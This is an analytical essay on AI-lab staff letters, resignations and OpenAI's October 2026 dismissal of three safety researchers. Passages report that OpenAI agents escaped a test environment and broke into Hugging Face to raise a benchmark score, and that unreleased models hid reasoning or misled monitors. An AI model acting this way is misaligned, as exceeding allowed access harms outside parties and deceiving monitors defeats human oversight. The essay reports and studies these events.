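If Anthropic completes its stock market listing, its employees would come under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects staff of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee who found that the company had misled investors about its safety tests might have a claim, even if the safety problem was too small to count as a catastrophic risk under California law. Reporting a dangerous model would not count as reporting fraud if the company had described the model honestly to investors.

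A listing would also make it easier to sell shares, though companies usually forbid staff to sell for about the first six months. After that, a former employee could sell her vested shares on the open market without waiting for the company to invite her to a tender offer, so a threat like the one OpenAI made in 2024 would lose most of its force. But if she knew about a serious fault that the company had not disclosed, insider trading law could prevent her from selling until the fault became public.

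## Staff letters and resignations in 2026

The OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 while still at the company all did so anonymously. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter about the dangers of advanced AI, most of them by name, and several of the company's leaders signed too. Two signatories later resigned in protest, and others warned publicly of catastrophe while keeping their jobs.

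### A letter the employers endorsed

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026, says that the leading AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow them all down together. The letter's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. It doesn't call for anyone to slow down now. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

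Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, in The Business Times, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An OpenAI researcher who signed therefore agreed with her employer's public position. Even one of Gouldner's locals could have signed happily, because a company afraid to slow down alone would benefit if its competitors had to slow down too.

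An earlier letter that year, "We Will Not Be Divided", is a better test of loyalty to an employer. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the military use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees urged them to resist the military's pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The signers were asking their own companies to give up business and siding with a competitor. Some may still have signed out of loyalty, as Google employees did in 2018 when they warned that Project Maven would damage the company's image.

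### What share of staff signed

thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on the evening of 28 July by the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
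| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's website for each company's name, which would also find company names in job titles and comments. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved the same day, gives slightly lower counts of 533, 330 and 191. These would change the shares only to 9.6, 3.2 and 1.9 percent.

The employee numbers are less reliable because they come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. The Google figure also seems to count only DeepMind employees, while the signatories included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. DeepMind's true share on that day was therefore probably below 1.9 percent.

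The list had grown to 1,324 names by 2 August, according to Willison (2026), and CNN's *Another AI employee quits over safety concerns* (2026) put the total at nearly 1,400. If signatures grew at the same rate at every company, about 12 percent of Anthropic's staff eventually signed.

Anthropic's larger share could mean that its staff worry more about AI, since many joined a company that presents itself as unusually careful. It could also mean that the organizers knew more people there, or that employees felt safer signing after their chief executive had. The list doesn't show who was invited or in what order people signed.

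Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Many of them probably signed before they knew their company would endorse the letter. Others may have worried about a future employer or abuse from strangers.

### The February resignations

Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig resigned from different companies within about a week of each other in February. Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic. In a letter posted on X, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to make sure an organization's principles guided its actions, Scripps News reported.

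Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in the *New York Times* that users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and that advertising based on this information could give OpenAI reasons to manipulate them. She also feared that the company was already eroding its own principles to keep people using the product. OpenAI had said it was exploring sustainable ways to make money. It did not respond to Scripps News.

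Sharma and Hitzig both judged organizations by their stated principles, as Gouldner's "dedicated" locals do, and neither needed to appeal to the standards of machine learning. Scripps News does not report whether they first complained to their managers, what they gave up financially or where they went next, so their decisions are hard to compare with Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers.

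### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher whom CNN described as relatively junior, announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told a reporter that the idea had developed gradually until "eventually it kind of snapped".

Coxon left two months before his first shares would have vested. If his grant vested evenly over four years, staying those two months would have earned him an eighth of it. He gave up a good deal of money by leaving then, unless he had another offer worth as much, and no report mentions one.

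Coxon's colleagues already knew about his worries. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, according to a *New York Times* report carried by *The Irish Times*. Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. The messages show that staff discussed the danger among themselves, but they don't show whether Coxon had raised it with a manager or used Anthropic's reporting channel.

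It isn't clear what Coxon could have reported through such a channel. He disagreed with Anthropic about whether to keep building the systems despite the risks. He was not revealing a test result that the company had hidden, and Amodei had been warning about similar risks for years. His case is therefore more like Project Maven, in which everyone knew what the company was doing, than the case of a researcher who finds an unreported fault.

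An Anthropic spokesperson told CNN that the company had always been open about AI's risks and built its models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October after three and a half years, which made him one of its longest-serving employees. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He was therefore well placed to know whether managers had left a researcher's finding out of one of those reports. In the parts of his resignation essay that thezvi quotes, he writes about OpenAI's culture and doesn't accuse the company of hiding a particular result.

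Robinson argued that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where careful planning and several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also called for new science to make sure more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching.

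Robinson took many of his standards from professions he did not claim to belong to, whereas Gouldner's cosmopolitans take theirs from their own field. A survey of commitment to machine learning would not measure this, so he might score low on professional loyalty even though he resigned over professional standards.

His proposal could also change who reports problems. An engineer a lab hired from aviation would bring habits and contacts from a field with formal accident investigations and licensing, and could ask former colleagues whether a missing test result was acceptable. She would still depend on the lab for her job, as the BART engineers depended on BART for theirs.

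Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the 2024 letter, said the core of Robinson's critique was correct. He described Robinson as sober and thoughtful and said that, as far as he knew, Robinson was not an effective altruist. Achiam was suggesting that Robinson had not arrived with the beliefs of the AI safety community, which the effective altruism movement helped to build. The blogger thezvi agreed that OpenAI's culture was broken but thought even the practices Robinson wanted would be too weak for AI much smarter than people.

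After three and a half years, Robinson would have earned most of a typical four-year grant of shares, so he may have given up a smaller part of his original grant than Coxon did. He doesn't say in the published passages of his essay how much he gave up or whether he had first pressed his case with OpenAI's leaders. After resigning, he said on *The Ezra Klein Show* that the difficulty with alignment was that "we don't know how" to do it.

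### Speaking while employed

Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon on the day Coxon announced his resignation. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill everyone, and that Anthropic had no plan for avoiding AI too intelligent to control. The *New York Times* reported his own estimate of the risk as more than 10 percent over the next decade, while CNN reported it as less than 10 percent. Hubinger soon added that, according to Anthropic's risk report, current systems had little chance of gaining that kind of power.

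Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all".

Each of them raised a concern publicly and stayed in their job, so a count of resignations would miss them. Their executives had also partly accepted what they were saying. Later that September, Hubinger quoted an essay by Amodei to support his own warning that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. He could criticise the industry's speed and still be loyal to Anthropic, particularly if he hoped to strengthen its leaders' case for slowing down.

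Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google also organized privately, in encrypted chats and at dinners. On 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She suggested that people consider leaving, and asked those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. Others have recorded video testimonies for the website frominside.ai.

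The Coalition is asking companies to keep their own promises. That aim could appeal equally to someone loyal to her company and to someone who has stopped trusting her managers and wants outside help, so membership wouldn't distinguish the two.

### Whether Coxon made others speak

According to thezvi, Coxon was the tipping point in a "preference cascade", in which people start to voice a view they had kept to themselves once they see others doing so. The timing supports this, since Hubinger spoke on the same day and Steele and Kirsch before the end of the week. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said that people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break".

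The July letter came out six weeks before Coxon resigned, so his resignation cannot explain it. Hubinger, Steele, Kirsch and Robinson signed it by name, as did Coxon, which showed publicly that they were worried about the pace of development. After Coxon resigned, three of the other four expressed that worry much more bluntly.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is a more likely cause of the rise in concern. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

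Nine people told the *New York Times* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met after the attack to discuss what to do. Coxon said the attack had increased his fears. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign" in his comment on the July letter. The attack therefore probably contributed to Coxon's resignation and to what others said afterwards.

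The attack doesn't explain everything either. In June, before it happened, Anthropic called on the major labs to consider a coordinated pause, The Business Times reported. The AI commentator Andrew Curran also noticed attitudes changing that month among people he knew at the labs, and he attributed the change to what they were seeing in internal tests, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. His account is anecdotal, but *Pacing the Frontier* is about automated research and doesn't mention the attack, and its organizers may well have started work on it before OpenAI's disclosure.

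The most likely explanation is that rapid progress had already worried many staff, the attack made their fears more urgent, and Coxon made it easier to express them strongly. The July letter may also have helped. John Schulman, who had moved to Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people would know how many others shared their concern and that those others would know it too. An employee who privately worries that a pause is unpopular has less to fear once she has seen a thousand colleagues and competitors sign.

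News coverage could make Coxon look more important than he was. Reporters had reason to look for similar statements after his resignation, so they may have quoted people who had already been saying much the same thing in August. A better test would compare what the same employees posted each week from May to October. If Coxon's resignation influenced them, their warnings should have become more frequent or blunter just after 8 September, including among people no reporter contacted.

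### Why people from rival companies worked together

Staff of rival companies cooperated on *Pacing the Frontier*, but this is weak evidence of loyalty to machine learning as a discipline. The signatories also included recruiters, salespeople and a company lawyer, for whom machine learning is an industry rather than a profession. Most of those who gave a reason in their comments wrote about competition, the speed of progress or the danger to society, and they hardly mentioned the norms of research.

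Some of them clearly belonged to the AI safety community. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because advanced AI could go very well or very badly. That community's ties across companies would make it easier to circulate a letter or start a group chat, so the community is probably a better explanation than the discipline for how people organized.

But many signatories built AI systems rather than studying their safety, and Robinson apparently did not come from the safety community. People can share a fear without belonging to the same profession or movement. Two engineers at rival companies who both think an AI system could kill their families could sign the same letter without feeling any loyalty to each other.

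Fear alone also doesn't determine what people do. One frightened researcher may leave, another may try to make her company safer than its competitors, and a third may keep quiet because she thinks public alarm will lead to bad laws. Their loyalties could influence these choices even if all three are afraid. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, wrote that he was concerned his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. He criticised his employer by name while still working for it.

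### Staff who disagreed or kept quiet

The signers of the July letter disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and opposed slowing down while competitors continued. Achiam also signed, but hoped any new government powers would not be excessive.

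Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, had also signed. After Robinson resigned, Miles Brundage said he regretted helping to popularize "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. Roon replied that the practice had been "a massive success", and that if AI had now become too dangerous to develop much further, OpenAI would have learned this from it. He could accept much of the evidence about danger and still defend his employer's record.

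At least 88 percent of Anthropic's staff and a larger share of OpenAI's did not sign the letter. Some must have disagreed with it, but others may have found it too weak, missed the invitation, or decided that the chief executive's signature was enough. Qureshi describes off-the-record interviews in which frontier-lab researchers gave motives ranging from optimism about humanity's future to a belief that nobody can stop the technology. Some feared joining a "permanent underclass", while others hoped to build a worthy successor to humanity. They acknowledged the risks but continued their work, so people who stay are not necessarily unaware of the danger.

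### The November report

In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a more serious dispute over models that the two companies had not released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates. They said the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

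Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Multiple employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Some of those who knew most about the models feared that executives would put profit before safety. These accounts are a much stronger sign of conflict with employers than the July letter, because the sources were discussing unreleased systems with a reporter and criticising their own leaders.

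Axios did not name these people, and some of the sources for the wider debate were outside the companies. It is unknown how many were current employees, so the report can't show how common their view was. It is also unclear how many had first taken their concerns to a manager or a safety committee. Those at the labs had good reason to remain anonymous, since California's SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists.

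They also had more to lose from a public alarm than in July, because Anthropic had since listed its shares on Nasdaq. The shares fell below their offering price in premarket trading on the day the report came out, IBTimes UK noted. The report did not necessarily cause the fall, but an employee who holds Anthropic shares now has to consider that her warning could quickly reduce their value.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. It also warned that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had made a similar point in his comment on the July letter, writing that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced systems beyond independent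 scrutiny.

If the companies do keep their most capable models to themselves, outsiders will depend even more on employees to learn what those models can do. Altman had told OpenAI staff in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its competitors, but that does not by itself protect an employee who discloses a worrying result. OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers in October, which gave its staff another reason to consider the risks of such a disclosure.

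## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang openly criticised the pace and direction of AI development while working on safety at OpenAI. They believe OpenAI dismissed them for this and for working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. It has published none of its evidence. The dispute is partly about conversations that one of the three had as part of his job.

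### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. Two employees of the evaluator METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt, a METR contractor who worked for another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

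Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. He talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

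Greenblatt was involved in another argument at OpenAI. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour, as OpenAI's researchers did when they investigated the attack. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve this ability. In summer 2026, staff at several companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in a channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

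By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sending him a copy.

### From a leak to three dismissals

On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones.

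According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Geo News (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on Thursday 1 October.

The three researchers sent a letter to board members and to three oversight bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. An OpenAI research leader answered it in a memo to staff on 7 October. The researchers published the letter on 8 October.

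They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers keep talking to those outside the company. They also wanted written guidance on working with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that it agreed about evaluators and monitoring but stood by the dismissals.

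### What each side says

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. According to the Associated Press (2026), he wrote on X that the company had dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

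Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had delegated the inbox to her for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't, and the messages appeared alongside her own on her phone. She opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive immediately.

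OpenAI says its investigation found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter." It says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it remains forgiving of good-faith mistakes. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

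| Disputed point | The researchers | OpenAI | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason | The written rule, and how OpenAI treated other staff who used Signal |
| The proposal sent to Greenblatt | OpenAI authorised the contact, and Balesni removed secrets | No detailed public answer | The authorisation and the copy Greenblatt received |
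| The executive's inbox | Wang tried to give up access and reported her mistake | The access itself was not a problem | Her requests to the IT department and the access records |
| The article about Astra | None of the three was the source | No published finding | Whatever OpenAI found about the source |
| The reason for the dismissals | Safety advocacy and work with outsiders | Repeated mishandling of sensitive information | The investigation file, and managers' messages before it began |

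Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI gave Korbak the METR role, investigated a leak, objected to the use of Signal and dismissed all three. Claims about what the researchers shared and why their managers dismissed them remain unproven.

The researchers have given the more specific account, which counts slightly in their favour because OpenAI could easily expose a false claim about an authorisation or an IT request. But OpenAI says their letter leaves out the serious breach, so everything in the letter could be true and the dismissals still justified. OpenAI may be withholding the details to protect the researchers' privacy or to avoid a lawsuit, but it would have the same reasons to say little if its case were weak.

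The disappearing messages make this harder to resolve, because they might have shown whether Korbak and Greenblatt discussed only the investigation or whether someone revealed a secret. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

Proof that the three researchers broke a rule would not settle whether OpenAI retaliated against them. If ten employees had used Signal in the same way and OpenAI dismissed only the three who criticised it, its enforcement of the rule would look like punishment for dissent. OpenAI should already have the records to compare how it treated employees, since its security team questioned other people as well. A fair comparison would also have to consider how sensitive each person's information was.

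The dismissals could also have been a mistake. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped they resulted from a badly run investigation, "paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI had reason to worry about spying. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the arrest of a Saudi national for allegedly bugging OpenAI's sensitive meetings. Frightened investigators might treat a deleted chat as evidence of guilt even if no one meant to silence a critic.

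### Authorised work or a leak

Talking to an outside evaluator normally counts as external reporting, but OpenAI had invited METR in, and Sam Altman had promised on 12 September to give evaluators more access. An employee who answered METR's questions that month could reasonably have thought she was carrying out company policy.

Greenblatt's roles made it less clear what OpenAI employees could share with him. He was investigating the attack for METR, working as Redwood's chief scientist, and campaigning for a rule about model designs. Messaging him about the attack could be part of Korbak's job, but sharing a detail of Astra's design in the same chat could be a serious leak. METR has since hired Greenblatt, which would make his affiliation clearer but would not settle what an OpenAI employee may discuss with him.

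The subject of the researchers' concern was also a trade secret. An employee can warn, without describing any model, that future models may hide their reasoning, but to show that a particular model already does, she may have to explain part of its design. Anthropic excludes model designs from what its staff should share with METR, so a similar warning could cause trouble there too.

Safety researchers at different companies often share ideas about common dangers, and Balesni's proposal needed competitors to cooperate. A promise by OpenAI alone would have put the company at a disadvantage if another lab gained from a less readable design. This gave him a reason to talk to outsiders even if he had nothing against his employer.

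The three seem to have been attached to OpenAI as well as to the safety community. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes passages in which they said they were "immensely proud" to have been on the team and credited OpenAI with having encouraged open disagreement. A commentator whom thezvi quotes said they had pushed the company to improve internally and defended it against criticism they thought unfair. Until the week OpenAI dismissed them, they might have scored high on the commitment scales for affection toward their employer.

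It isn't clear that the three researchers were whistleblowers. They say they raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and shared nothing with outsiders that they weren't allowed to share. If so, they did their jobs by reporting internally. If OpenAI is right that they mishandled secrets, they may have disclosed something externally, though perhaps by accident rather than to expose a danger.

The dismissals complicate the choice for a researcher whose managers have omitted her finding from a safety report. Showing the full test to an outside evaluator still looks sensible, but she would want written permission first, and her managers would learn from the request what she planned to disclose.

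### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 after another leak investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what either man was alleged to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

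He and Balesni each say they had raised a safety or security concern with the board or one of its members, and had removed confidential material from a document before showing it to outsiders. In both cases OpenAI cited the handling of information and denied punishing anyone for raising a concern.

Aschenbrenner at least knew which document OpenAI objected to, so outsiders could debate whether sharing it deserved dismissal. thezvi thinks this made the company look worse and may be partly why it said so little in 2026. Unlike Korbak's, Aschenbrenner's contact with outsiders was not part of an investigation that OpenAI had arranged. Company politics may also explain his dismissal, since he says he refused to sign the November 2023 letter demanding the board's resignation and had been an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who voted to dismiss Altman.

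Two similar cases make retaliation more plausible, but people who talk to outsiders also have more chances to break confidentiality rules. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers dismisses everyone who breaks these rules, whatever their opinions. If five of the 50 who regularly work with outsiders break them, and two of the other 950 do, then five of the seven people it dismisses will come from a group that makes up 5% of its researchers. If that group consists mainly of safety researchers, the company will seem to be targeting them even though it treats everyone alike.

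Wang said the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. That dispute did not concern shared information, so it bears only on whether OpenAI finds other reasons to remove critics, and judging that would require knowing whether the accusation was true.

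### What happened in October and November

METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but later in October the company announced that it had run a pilot embedding METR and Redwood staff to assess its safety systems, and that contracts with other assessors were coming. OpenAI had not ended its work with METR, despite the redactions METR described.

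OpenAI does not appear to have published the guidance on staff contact with outside groups that the letter requested. Korbak was still calling for clear rules when he spoke to the *Journal* later that month. thezvi regards such rules as an early test of whether the company means what it says about open discussion. OpenAI can agree that outside evaluators are important without committing itself to much, but a written rule would limit what it could punish later.

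The Safety and Security Committee could review the case without making the investigation file public. The committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, oversees safety and security practices across the company. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He previously worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. There is no sign that his appointment was a response to the letter or that the committee has reviewed the dismissals.

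Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November.

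The lawmakers also cited a *New York Times* report that, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If this account is accurate, it is more direct evidence about internal reporting than the dismissals are, because the employees took a specific danger to people who could have acted on it. It would be useful to know what happened to those two employees afterwards.

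On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. The opening of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack and OpenAI's testing, not the dismissals. But the state may seek internal records to support its claims about culture, and those records could show how managers handled warnings from staff. None of the three researchers is known to have filed a lawsuit.

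### Whether other staff became afraid to speak

A chilling effect occurs when fear of punishment stops people from doing something they are allowed to do. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. Wang worried that employees would not tell auditors "what's really going on". Such silence would weaken even a well-designed audit, because evaluators need staff to tell them which records to look at.

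The three researchers' evidence is second-hand, and they want to show that OpenAI treated them badly. They may also hear mostly from sympathetic colleagues. In his account of the dispute, thezvi noted that no current OpenAI staff had commented on it. Staff may have been afraid, or they may have been following legal advice or waiting for more facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo had already told Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that there was a chilling effect at OpenAI on publishing research about the risks of very capable AI. A survey showing that OpenAI's staff are afraid now would therefore not show that the October dismissals frightened them. Unlike Kokotajlo, the three researchers remembered a company where people could disagree openly until the week of the dismissals. Conditions may have improved after 2024 or differed between teams.

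Some insiders were still talking in November, when more than two dozen people discussed unreleased models with Mills. But they spoke anonymously to a reporter, and some did not work at the labs. If the dismissals made staff wary of talking to evaluators under their own names, anonymous leaks could become more common and official reports rarer.

The best evidence would be monthly counts of internal reports and contacts with evaluators at OpenAI and another lab. Suppose reports at OpenAI fell from 30 a month before October to 18 afterwards, while those at the other lab fell from 40 to 36. The other lab's reports fell by a tenth, so OpenAI's might have fallen to 27 without the dismissals. The remaining drop of nine would be consistent with staff being afraid to report problems. It could also have come from OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models, since fewer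 tests find fewer faults. A better comparison would use the number of reports per hundred tests.

Evaluators inside OpenAI could record how many employees accept an invitation to talk, how many ask for anonymity and how many report a problem unprompted. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's anonymous survey might provide evidence sooner, because it opened before the dismissals. If it recorded when people responded, its organizers could check whether OpenAI employees reported more fear after 1 October and whether employees of other companies did too. But the organizers have promised not to compare companies, and the most frightened employees may not have responded.
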